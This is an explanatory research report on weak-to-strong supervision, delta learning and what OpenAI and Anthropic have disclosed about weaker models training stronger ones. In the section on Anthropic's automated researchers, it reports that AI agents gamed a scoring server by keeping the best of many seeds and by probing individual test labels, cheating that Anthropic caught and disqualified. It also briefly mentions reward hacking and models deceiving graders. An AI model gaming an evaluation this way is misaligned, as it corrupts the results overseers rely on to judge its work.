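Imitation's failure here is surprising because in Geng and colleagues' experiments it helped whenever the writer was stronger than the student, and Qwen3-32B scored about 13 points higher than this student. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-32B's answers were worse than the ones the student had already been trained on. If so, the writer's benchmark score is a poor guide to whether imitation will help, and the developer also has to consider the student's earlier training data.

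The gains also lasted through the next stage of training. The team ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7B model, with and without preference tuning first:

| Training after supervised finetuning | Average on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 70.1 |
| Preference tuning | 72.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| Preference tuning, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

These are single runs, so differences of about a point could be noise. On AIME, preference tuning also increased the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. This suggests that it could solve some problems it couldn't solve before, besides solving others more reliably.

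### Combining the pairs with a judge

For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues combined delta learning with pairs of answers that a GPT model had judged. They first tried to update the older judging method by using GPT-4.1 as the judge and newer models to write the answers. The resulting data did no better than the previous generation's. Nearly all the newer models wrote good answers, so the chosen and rejected answers were too similar.

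The remedy was to make the rejected answers worse. The team made sure that weak models contributed an answer to every prompt, then always rejected the answer with the lowest score. The table gives the average on nine benchmarks for a development version of the 7B model:

| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's preference data | 55.5 |
| Updated judge and writers | 55.4 |
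| The same, with weak writers included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the lowest-scoring answer rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen3 pairs together | 60.4 |

The Qwen3 pairs did about as well as the best judged pairs, and the mixture beat both. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the two sources complement each other. But much of the mixture's advantage, including about two-thirds of its lead over the Qwen3 pairs, comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The mixture scored 66.9 on that benchmark, compared with 53.6 for the judged pairs and 49.5 for the Qwen3 pairs.

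With the Qwen3 pairs, scores on a chat benchmark and a logic benchmark stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 examples, while AIME scores were still rising. The team therefore tried several dataset sizes and learning rates and chose the best combination.

The chosen answers also tended to be longer. In a fifth of the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen answer was longer by at least 564 tokens. Training on such pairs would teach the student to be wordy, so for chat and multi-turn conversations, the team kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores at first, but the more concise model performed better after reinforcement learning.

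### Is delta learning weak-to-strong supervision?

Olmo 3 used a weak model only to write the answers that the student was trained to avoid. Qwen3-32B, which wrote most of the preferred answers, was larger and more capable than the 7B student. The 32B version of Olmo 3 Think had as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, but before preference tuning it scored 75.8 on LiveCodeBench and 66.2 on AIME 2025, compared with 90.2 and 70.9 for Qwen3-32B. Olmo 3 therefore supports the claim that a contrast between answers can help where imitation hurts, but it doesn't show that two weak models are enough to train a stronger one.

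Geng and colleagues' Tülu experiments come closer, especially the one in which Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.5B wrote the paired responses. Both models were smaller than the student and scored well below it on average, and no stronger model labelled the pairs. If the two models together count as the teacher, the teacher was weaker than the student.

This setup still differs from the one Burns and colleagues studied in 2023. Their student was a pretrained model that learned a task from weak labels alone, whereas Tülu-3-8B-SFT was already an assistant and had learned from strong data. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is misleading here because it includes performance the student already had. With the 1.5B model as the teacher and the original Tülu 3 data as the ceiling, the trained student's PGR is 78%, but it would have been 66% before any preference tuning.

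It is more useful to compare the weak pairs' gains with the gain from the original strong data, which was 5.8 points. The 1.5B and 0.5B pair added 2.1 points, a little over a third as much, and the 3B and 1.5B pair added 6.2.

### What the student learns from the pairs

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the chosen answer helps in reasoning tasks because it is more often correct. The student was an 8B Nemotron reasoning model, and a 4B model from the same family wrote all the answers to about 3,500 mathematics problems. The team made four sets of pairs, covering every combination of correct and incorrect answers.

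All four sets improved the student, raising its mathematics average from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0. Training the student to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones worked best, but even the reverse helped. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning and relatively little from the final answer.

When two answers come from the same model and are both correct, nothing obvious makes the chosen one better. If the student still improves, some of the gain may come from DPO training itself rather than from the delta. Geng and colleagues' controls count against this explanation, because pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing and reversed pairs did harm. However, the two papers used different students and tasks, and the gains in the correctness experiment were at most two points.

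The same paper supports the original hypothesis more directly. Lee and colleagues paired answers from two s1 reasoning models, preferring the 7B model's answer to the 3B model's without checking whether either was correct. DPO on these pairs improved the student about as much as DPO on DeepSeek-R1's answers, which the researchers had sorted into correct and incorrect. Training the student to imitate the 7B model's answers made it worse, while training it to imitate DeepSeek-R1's made it better.

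The team kept s1-3B as the writer of the rejected answers and used stronger models, up to a 49B Nemotron, to write the chosen ones. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but science and programming scores improved steadily as the stronger models were swapped in, even though all the training problems were mathematical. In ratings by GPT-OSS-120B, the gap in reasoning quality between the chosen and rejected answers also widened. On a five-point scale for how well each step follows from the last, it grew from 0.96 to 2.08.

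Selecting pairs carefully can reduce the number needed. When s1-32B wrote the chosen answers, training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps in reasoning quality matched or beat training on all 16,500. The best selection criterion was the logical flow between steps. However, a 120-billion-parameter judge selected the pairs, so this version loses the main advantage of delta learning, which is that it needs no strong model.

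### When the student learns style

The least favourable results come from October 2026. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, took a preference dataset that the Allen Institute had built for a 1B model from many models' answers, with a language model as the judge. They replaced the answers with ones from a single pair of models and trained six students of 1.5B to 8B. The table gives the change in each student's average on seven benchmarks, in percentage points:

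| Student | Original data | Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B | Average of five pairs | Nine writers, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.15 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +1.64 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | −1.02 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | −0.71 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | +1.14 | −2.99 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Aya 23 8B | +1.77 | +0.76 | Not tested | Not tested |

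The original data worked better for every student, and the Qwen3 pair made three of them worse. The prompts don't seem to be the problem, because the 1B OLMo 2 model that the Allen Institute designed the dataset for gained 4.80 points from the original data but lost 0.14 on average with the single pairs.

Curci and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. Suppose a student tries to tell chosen from rejected answers by looking only at one stylistic feature, such as bullet points. With a fixed pair of writers, the best accuracy it can reach is

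accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × |rate in chosen answers − rate in rejected answers|

If the larger writer uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the student can identify the chosen answer 75% of the time from the bullet points alone. More data doesn't help, because the same two writers produce every pair. When a judge chooses between answers from many writers, a given style appears in both chosen and rejected answers, so it is a less reliable clue.

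The data contained clues of this kind. Qwen3-4B's answers were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of answer pairs, while in the original dataset the chosen answer was longer in only 55%. Two pairs of OLMo 2 models had no such difference in length. Curci and colleagues checked for formatting differences in one of these model pairs and in another picked as an extreme case. For school mathematics problems, they trained a classifier on eleven features, such as bold text and the markers around the final answer. It separated chosen from rejected answers well for one model pair and perfectly for the other.

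With single-pair data, students also learned to tell chosen answers from rejected ones about 27 percentage points more accurately during training, but their benchmark scores did not improve to match. This looks like reward hacking, but the evidence is indirect. The team did not remove the stylistic clues and retrain, which would show whether the clues caused the poor results.

As a partial test of the explanation, the researchers used more writers. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and always chose the answer from the higher tier. This method used no judge and beat the average single pair for three of the four students, but it fell well short of the original data.

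These experiments test single pairs and provide little evidence about weak teachers in particular. The larger writers had up to 32 billion parameters. One pair was Gemma 2 27B and 9B. Both scored about 80% on school mathematics problems, while the five students trained on their answers started between 45% and 55%. Tülu got worse in a similar setup, where both writers were much stronger than the student.

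These results still conflict with Geng and colleagues'. OLMo 2 7B gained 5 points from a single Qwen2.5 pair, while OLMo 2 1B gained less than one point from any of the five pairs here. Length may be part of the reason. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens compared with 777), partly because the weakest models sometimes repeated themselves until they ran out of space. The student therefore could not easily learn to prefer the chosen answers just by favoring longer ones. Training both OLMo students on both sets of pairs would show whether the pairs or the size of the student made the difference.

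### Several pairs at once

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, looked for a way to use several pairs whose writers were all weaker than the student. For each pair, they trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for Qwen3-8B and left the model itself unchanged. They then merged the adapters into one by breaking each into its main directions of change, rotating these to line up with those of the best adapter, and averaging them.

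| Training of Qwen3-8B | Reasoning (four benchmarks) | Web-style search (seven benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 50.7 |
| Best single pair | 77.2 | 53.7 |
| All pairs in one training run | 74.9 | 52.8 |
| Merged adapters, plain average | 76.5 | 56.9 |
| Merged adapters, rotated first | 79.3 | 58.0 |

The reasoning experiments used three pairs of weak models and the search experiments used four. Each pair improved the student on its own, by 0.2 to 4.7 points. Merging beat the best single pair by 2.1 points in reasoning and 4.3 in search. The best reasoning pair came from small DeepSeek-R1 models, which DeepSeek had distilled from the full R1, so some of the ability behind this "weak" signal came from a much stronger model.

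Sun and colleagues found that training on all the pairs together did worse than training on the best one. This is compatible with Curci and colleagues' finding that mixing writers helped, because they compared the mixture with the average pair. Sun and colleagues' joint training also did about as well as a typical single pair, or slightly better.

Merging seems to work because different pairs encourage different habits. A student trained on one search pair adapted its searches in 89% of cases to what it had found, but verified information in only 5%. After training on another pair, the figures were 15% and 76%. The merged model did both more than half the time.

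Sun and colleagues also checked how often the larger model gave the better answer. For most pairs they couldn't tell, because both answers were right or both were wrong. Among the rest, the larger model was right in 84 to 89% of search pairs but only about 66% of reasoning pairs. The student therefore improved even though about a third of the reasoning labels that could be checked were wrong. This fits the logistic-regression proof, which requires only that the chosen answers be better on average.

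Some pairs failed. ZeroSearch trains search models against a simulated search engine, and training a student to prefer the answers of its 7B model over those of its 3B model lowered the student's score on one search benchmark by 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues suspect the simulator gave the two models tasks of different difficulty, so they learned different things and the larger was not simply a better version of the smaller. They had a similar failure with models from another self-training method. Developers can't yet predict which pairs will work, so they have to train on each one and test the result.

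### Using changes in probability

A small model can also train a larger one through its probabilities, without writing answers for the larger model to compare. Geng and colleagues point to weak-to-strong preference optimization, a 2024 method by Wenhong Zhu and colleagues. It compares a 1.5B model's probabilities before and after alignment, and uses the change to align a 7B model. The larger model learns what alignment changed in the smaller one, so it isn't trained to copy the smaller model's gaps in knowledge.

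The same signal would suit on-policy distillation, where a weak teacher would otherwise pass on its mistakes. If the student learned only from how training had changed the teacher, most of the mistakes the teacher made both before and after training would cancel out, as they do in a preference pair. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Nvidia have trained released models with on-policy distillation, but they used more conventional teachers, either larger models or specialist models for each field.

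## What have closed labs disclosed about weaker models training stronger ones?

OpenAI has disclosed that it trains new models partly on data from smaller or earlier ones, but has published almost nothing about how it does this or how much the data helps. Anthropic has published two detailed experiments. In April 2026, a weak-to-strong method that worked on small open models made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4. In August 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 built a small training set that brought an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's score on a safety audit.

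OpenAI's statements establish that it trains models on data from weaker ones. Anthropic's experiments on whether a weak-to-strong method works at production scale had mixed results. Nobody has yet published evidence that settles whether such a method contributed to a released model.

### Smaller models' data in GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, as a research preview in February 2025. In the model's system card, OpenAI (2025) describes "new, scalable alignment techniques" for training larger and more powerful models "with data derived from smaller models". The company credits these techniques with making GPT-4.5 easier to steer, better at understanding nuance and more natural in conversation.

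The statement shows that smaller models supplied data for aligning a released model. OpenAI doesn't name those models, describe the data or say how much there was. The phrase "derived from" could cover example answers, preference labels, scores or token probabilities. The passage doesn't cite a paper or connect the techniques to the 2023 weak-to-strong experiment. The card's introduction lists "new supervision techniques" separately from supervised finetuning and RLHF, which suggests that OpenAI saw them as an addition to its usual pipeline.

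The smaller models may not have been weaker. Because GPT-4.5 was the largest model OpenAI had built, all of its other models counted as smaller, including reasoning models that beat GPT-4.5 on some tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) gives these scores:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
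| MMMLU (multilingual knowledge) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |

A chat model such as GPT-4o seems a likelier source of the data than o3-mini, because the improvements OpenAI lists all concern conversation, but this is a guess. GPT-4o was smaller than GPT-4.5 and weaker on every test in the table. If the data came from o3-mini instead, GPT-4.5 learned from a model that was far better at mathematics.

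OpenAI hasn't published a test of how much its techniques for training on data from smaller models contributed to GPT-4.5's performance. In three sets of comparisons, people preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o between 56.8% and 63.2% of the time. GPT-4.5 also scored 78% on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, compared with 28% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4.5 had much more extensive pretraining too. To isolate the effect of the data, OpenAI would have to train the same base model with and without it.

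### o3's curriculum for GPT-5

At the GPT-5 launch in August 2025, an OpenAI researcher said the company had used o3, its previous reasoning model, to write a "synthetic curriculum" that taught GPT-5 complex topics better than raw web text could. Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary* includes an automatic transcript of the livestream, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI's New GPT-5 Can Write Software on Demand* also reports the remark. The researcher called the techniques experimental and said they foreshadowed a loop in which each generation of models increasingly helps train the next.

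The remark names the teacher, which the GPT-4.5 card doesn't, but leaves out the size of the curriculum, the stage of training and any comparison with a model trained without the curriculum.

o3 was certainly the older model, and in most of the results that OpenAI presented it was also the weaker one. It scored 69.1% on SWE-bench to GPT-5's 74.9%, and 47% to GPT-5's 64% on the hard part of an internal test of instruction following. But GPT-5 is a family of models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) presents gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, and the faster gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of questions correctly without web access, o3 answered 54% and gpt-5-main answered 46%. The researcher didn't say which of the models learned from the curriculum. If gpt-5-main did, its teacher was the stronger model on at least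 this test.

Whether o3 was weaker than its student also depends on the stage of training. The researcher described a deepening interaction between pretraining and reasoning, so o3 may have written pretraining text. If so, o3 was a finished reasoning model teaching a student that could not yet hold a conversation, and it was weaker only than the model that student later became. Likewise, the Qwen2.5 models that wrote pretraining text for Qwen3 were weaker only than the finished Qwen3 models.

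The system card's account of the training data lists public internet data, data from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate, but not o3's curriculum. OpenAI announced that curriculum the day it published the card, so a system card that doesn't mention weaker models' data is poor evidence that the lab doesn't use any.

The card also describes two other steps where a weaker model may have been used. OpenAI used safety classifiers to keep harmful material out of the training data, as it had for GPT-4.5. Such classifiers are usually much smaller than the models they protect, but OpenAI doesn't give their sizes. It also scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, and used the scores as a reward in training, but it doesn't say what produced them.

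### GPT-6 Astra and the European form

The most specific disclosure is in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic training data. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the template includes a field for the publicly available models that generated any synthetic data.

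OpenAI adds that it used specialised models, some its own and some from third parties, where training data was comparatively scarce. These models, which OpenAI doesn't name, may have written examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding, work with images, safety and evaluation.

The three named teachers belong to an earlier generation than their student. They were probably also weaker in alignment, since OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company attributes the improvement to changes ranging from what data it used in pretraining to how it graded answers during reinforcement learning.

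The form has no question about how much of the training data is synthetic or what the synthetic data achieved. OpenAI ticked the highest category for text, more than 10 trillion tokens, and the older models could have written a tiny share of that or a large one. The form therefore confirms that the practice continued into late 2026, but it doesn't show whether it mattered.

Anthropic has said less about its training data. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, mentions synthetic data in the training mix. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed. Synthetic data doesn't by itself indicate a weaker teacher, because it could come from a model of any strength, including an earlier checkpoint of the same model. The European rules also apply to Anthropic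 and Google, so both companies have to answer in their summaries the question that led OpenAI to name its teachers.

### Nine agents and a small student

Anthropic's research on weak-to-strong methods is much easier to examine. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues described giving the weak-to-strong problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Two team members, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, had also worked on OpenAI's 2023 paper.

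The weak teacher was a 0.5B-parameter Qwen1.5 chat model, and the student was the 4B Qwen3 base model. In the main task, a model read two chat replies and predicted which one people preferred. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, where it could train models and run experiments, and shared its findings with the others on a forum. The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could send their predictions to a server, which returned the performance gap recovered (PGR).

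Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, or 800 hours combined, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these suggestions quickly settled on similar ideas and reached just under three times the human result.

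The researchers then applied two of the best methods to new tasks, in which the models judged whether mathematical answers and computer programs were correct. The top method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The runner-up reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. Wen and colleagues explain that the runner-up relied heavily on the student's judgement before training, which was much poorer for code.

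The method would probably score below 0.97 on fresh data. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test results influenced their choices. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the best result. Others worked out individual labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether PGR rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating, and the results in mathematics and coding suggest that the top method's gains did not come only from exploiting the test set.

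The agents also had help that a real weak supervisor would lack. The server needed correct labels to calculate PGR, which nobody would have for a task that only a superhuman model could do. The finished methods train on weak labels alone, but the agents found them by repeatedly checking against the correct labels, so it matters a lot whether the methods transfer to new tasks and models.

### Correcting weak labels with the student's judgement

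For a trial at production scale, the team chose a method that the agents had called EM Posterior. It had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. It assumes that the untrained student already has a useful opinion about which reply is better, and uses that opinion to correct the teacher's labels:

1. The strong base model chooses between the two replies several times, under different prompts and with the replies in both orders. The gap between its probabilities for the two choices shows how strongly it prefers one.
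2. A statistical model estimates how reliable the weak teacher is on each example. It considers the teacher's confidence, the strength and stability of the base model's preference, and whether the two models agree.
3. Bayes' rule combines the base model's preference with the teacher's label to give a corrected probability.
4. The student trains on the corrected probabilities. Its new predictions then replace the base model's preferences, and the correction and training repeat for a second round.

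If the teacher picks reply B, the corrected probability that reply A is better is

P(A) = p × (1 − r) / (p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × r)

Here p is the base model's probability for A, and r is the teacher's estimated reliability. This simplified version assumes that the teacher is equally reliable whichever reply is better. Some invented values show how it behaves:

| Base model's probability for A | Teacher's reliability | Corrected probability for A |
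|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 73% |
| 80% | 90% | 31% |
| 52% | 60% | 42% |

In the first row, the base model is confident and the teacher is unreliable, so the label changes from B to A. In the second, the teacher is reliable enough that its label stands. In the third, the base model has almost no preference, so the correction barely changes the teacher's label.

Burns and colleagues' confidence loss also let the student's own predictions outweigh the teacher's. EM Posterior adds an estimate of when the student's predictions should take precedence.

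### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues applied EM Posterior to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure and a dataset comparing the helpfulness of chat replies. Their best configuration gained half a point on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise.

They traced the failure to the base model's preferences, which were too weak on production data to correct many labels (the case in the table's last row). They suspect the model had knowledge they failed to draw out, because they only asked it to answer "A" or "B" with a single token. They did not try letting it reason before choosing, or comparing the probabilities it assigned to the text of each reply. They also warn that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets the agents used to develop them.

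The runner-up failed in coding for a similar reason. In both cases the method depended on an untrained model's judgement, and that judgement wasn't good enough.

The 2023 experiment also got its worst results on ChatGPT preference data. Production comparisons may be harder because the differences between two capable assistants' replies are often small and people disagree about them, as InstructGPT's contractors often did. A base model's slight preference for one reply may reflect real ambiguity.

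Reports of the trial differ on which method it tested. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also describes it as the best. But Wen and colleagues call it one of the top performers, and its score of 0.78 was well below the record of 0.97. Another method, which searched the student's internal activations for a direction that separates true from false, reached 0.93. Anthropic says it evaluated a single idea on Sonnet 4, so the method that scored 0.97 remains untested at that scale.

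The half-point gain also can't be converted into a PGR, because Wen and colleagues don't identify a weak teacher for this trial or say how well Sonnet 4 would have done with correct labels. If correct labels would have added only one point, half a point would be a substantial recovery, though still too small to distinguish from chance.

### Sonnet 5 as a researcher for Opus 4.8

The weaker model had a different role in the second experiment. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) mostly covers Opus 4.8 agents that worked on much weaker open models. For each of ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, the agents devised training methods that reduced the problem on public benchmarks.

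In one experiment the team reversed the roles and had Claude Sonnet 5, as the researcher, improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had been through some initial supervised training, including on data relevant to alignment, but not most of Anthropic's production alignment training. Chen and colleagues put Sonnet 5 only slightly below Opus 4.8, at 156 versus 158, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

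Sonnet 5 could design training data but not new training methods, so each attempt took few resources. Petri, an automated audit, placed each trained checkpoint in simulated conversations and scored its behaviour. The audit covered all ten problems at once, because reducing one can make another worse. The team rejected any dataset that significantly worsened one of the ten, made the model more likely to suspect it was being tested, or led it to refuse more harmless requests.

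Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples that Sonnet 5 had built from simple templates and public datasets. The resulting model closed 65% of the safety gap, the distance between the checkpoint's original audit score and a perfect one. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72% on the same audit.

The nine-tenths figure is not a PGR, because its baseline is the student's score before training rather than the teacher's score. It doesn't show whether the trained checkpoint behaved better than Sonnet 5.

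### Why the ban on distillation matters

The study's rules prohibited Sonnet 5 from writing thousands of good answers for the checkpoint to imitate. This would have been the easiest way to improve the checkpoint, since Sonnet 5 is itself an aligned assistant. A monitoring model read the code for each method and rejected any that distilled data from Sonnet 5 or another frontier model, used benchmark data, or had a larger model generate examples.

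Because of the ban, Sonnet 5 had to work out which examples would change the checkpoint's behaviour. Otherwise, a good result might have shown only that one aligned model can pass its behaviour to another. In the experiments on small open models, 74% of the agents' methods used text written by the target model, so the target often learned from selected or corrected versions of its own output.

Sonnet 5 still counts as a teacher in the broad sense used for weak-to-strong supervision, because it selected and constructed what the stronger model learned from. But its role was closer to that of the human researchers who usually design such datasets. Unlike the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments, the checkpoint was not learning to reproduce its teacher's judgements.

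The auditor also had some influence, because its scores determined which dataset won. In the audits of the small open models, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran the conversations and judged them. If it did the same for Opus 4.8, two weaker models provided the supervision, one by proposing the data and the other by grading the outcome.

### How far the result goes

The 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts, measured with the audit that guided the search, so it probably overstates how well the dataset would do on a new test. Chen and colleagues make the same point about the small-model experiments, where choosing the best of roughly 150 noisy scores inflates the result. In those experiments, the top method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw, which is some evidence that such searches find real improvements.

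Chen and colleagues caution that they treated and measured only ten problems, so the finding does not apply to alignment as a whole. They also did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This gap matters for a production model because later training could undo the gains by teaching it to take shortcuts or deceive its graders again.

Unmeasured side effects are another risk. In the small-model experiments, methods were rejected if they significantly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following, but the tests were short. Scores on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval fell in all ten of the main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet all ten passed because the drops were within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse in a model's abilities but can't show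 that they are unchanged.

In its summary of the study, Anthropic calls the winning dataset roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. If the figure compares numbers of examples, the production procedure uses about 36 million. However, Sonnet 5 optimised for ten audited problems, while production training has to prepare a model for everything its users might ask. Anthropic mentions political bias as one problem the study left out.

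The study's evidence on scale is more encouraging than the Sonnet 4 trial's. Methods the agents developed on open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, though none of those had more than 14 billion parameters. For Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 searched directly on the production-grade checkpoint, so no method had to transfer from a small model. That may be why it succeeded and EM Posterior did not, although the tasks were also very different.

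### Has any of this reached a released model?

Neither experiment shows how Anthropic trained a model for release. The Sonnet 4 trial produced no improvement worth adopting, and the August study used the released Opus 4.8 as a comparison. Chen and colleagues describe their work on the early checkpoint as preliminary and plan further research on production-grade models.

GPT-4.5 is the closest candidate for a closed-lab model trained with help from weaker ones. OpenAI released it to ChatGPT subscribers and developers, and says that techniques using data from smaller models improved it. In the launch announcement, OpenAI says it hopes this work will "serve as a foundation for aligning even more capable future models", which was also the purpose of the 2023 research. Adrien Ecoffet, a co-author of the 2023 paper, is one of the model's listed research contributors.

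These facts make a connection plausible, but they would also be true if GPT-4o had only written or ranked many chat replies, as older models have done for many open models. To show that GPT-4.5 is a case of weak-to-strong generalization, OpenAI would have to identify the smaller model and report how well both teacher and student performed the task that the data taught.

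## Which practices came before the safety research, and which credit it?

Developers used small filters and reward models well before OpenAI published its weak-to-strong paper in December 2023. By then, Meta had also used a 7B model to write training examples for larger models. The clearest examples of training with repeated rounds of weak teachers, and with preference pairs written by two weak models, came later. Nvidia says OpenAI's paper inspired its work on Nemotron-4 340B. The Allen Institute doesn't cite the paper for Olmo 3, but it does cite two works that cite it.

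These citations don't show how much the research mattered. Reward models came out of earlier safety research, so a practice can predate the weak-to-strong paper and still owe a good deal to safety work. Developers also had reasons to use weaker models regardless of the research, mainly cost and a shortage of human labels.

### Before and after December 2023

| Practice | Early published example | Date |
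|---|---|---|
| A small model filters training text | CCNet's n-gram model, then GPT-3's classifier | 2019 and 2020 |
| A small reward model trains a larger policy | InstructGPT | March 2022 |
| A smaller model writes training examples | Code Llama | August 2023 |
| *OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper* | | *December 2023* |
| Each student becomes the next teacher | Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 |
| An older model labels pages for its successor's filter | Llama 3 | July 2024 |
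| Two weak models write preference pairs | Delta learning | July 2025 |

These are publication dates, and the work began earlier. This matters most for Llama 3. Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024 and had to prepare their training data before pretraining, so Llama 2 may have labelled the web pages before the weak-to-strong paper appeared. Nvidia, by contrast, aligned Nemotron-4 during a pretraining run that started the month the paper appeared, so its researchers could have read the paper before choosing a method.

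A later date doesn't make a practice new, either. Nemotron-4's successive teachers had a close precedent in image recognition more than four years earlier.

### Pseudo-labels and Noisy Student

In pseudo-labelling, one model labels unlabelled data, and another model trains on the result. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, cite examples going back to 2013. They trace distillation, a related method, to 2006, when its purpose was to compress a large model into a small one. They say the 2023 paper reverses the usual arrangement by making the teacher the weaker model.

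The reversal was less sudden than that suggests. In late 2019 Qizhe Xie and colleagues introduced Noisy Student, a method for training image classifiers:

1. A teacher trains on images with correct labels.
2. The teacher labels a much larger collection of unlabelled images.
3. A student at least as large as the teacher trains on both sets, with noise such as distorted images making its task harder.
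4. The student becomes the teacher, and the process repeats.

The teacher labels clean images, and the student has to predict the same labels from distorted versions. This forces the student to learn something more robust than the teacher's exact behaviour, and the student can end up more accurate than the teacher.

Burns and colleagues cite Noisy Student in their related-work section, along with a 2018 paper by Tommaso Furlanello and colleagues in which the student was also at least as capable as its teacher. They note that, unlike the students in their own experiment, those students started from random parameters and had access to correct labels. The 2023 experiment also used a much wider gap in ability, which Burns and colleagues compare to a third-grade-level supervisor teaching a twelfth-grade-level student.

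| | Noisy Student | OpenAI's main experiment | Nemotron-4, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student at the start | Random parameters | Pretrained | Pretrained |
| Correct labels for the student | Yes | No | For some tasks |
| Student's size | Equal to the teacher's or larger | Usually much larger | Much larger |
| Student becomes the next teacher | Yes | No | Yes |

On method alone, Nvidia could have credited either Noisy Student or the OpenAI experiment for Nemotron-4. Nemotron-4 trains in a loop and uses some correct answers, as Noisy Student does, and it relies on a pretrained student to surpass a much smaller teacher, as the OpenAI experiment does.

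The safety research borrowed from ordinary machine learning. Burns and colleagues describe their problem as a special type of weakly supervised learning, the study of training on unreliable labels. They acknowledge that their most successful method for the language tasks, the auxiliary confidence loss, resembles one that Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio published in 2004. They added a harder version of the problem, because a weak model gets particular kinds of question wrong, whereas much research on noisy labels assumes that errors occur at random.

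### The safety origins of reward models

Learning from human preferences has a different history. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on the choices and trained the agent on the reward model's scores. Several of the researchers, including Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, worked on AI safety.

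Burns and colleagues class this paper and InstructGPT as alignment research, in the branch that studies how people can supervise existing models. They criticise that branch for assuming good human supervision, though two of them, Leike and Jeff Wu, had also co-written InstructGPT. Leo Gao, another co-author of the weak-to-strong paper, had led the study of over-optimised reward models and, before that, The Pile, a dataset whose text filter was modelled on GPT-3's. However one separates safety research from ordinary model development, some of the same people worked on both.

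Researchers concerned with safety developed the reward model, but OpenAI kept InstructGPT's small to save computing resources and keep training stable. Those reasons are unrelated to supervising a system more capable than its supervisor. Text filters have no comparable link to safety research. OpenAI built GPT-3's classifier to get better text out of a web crawl.

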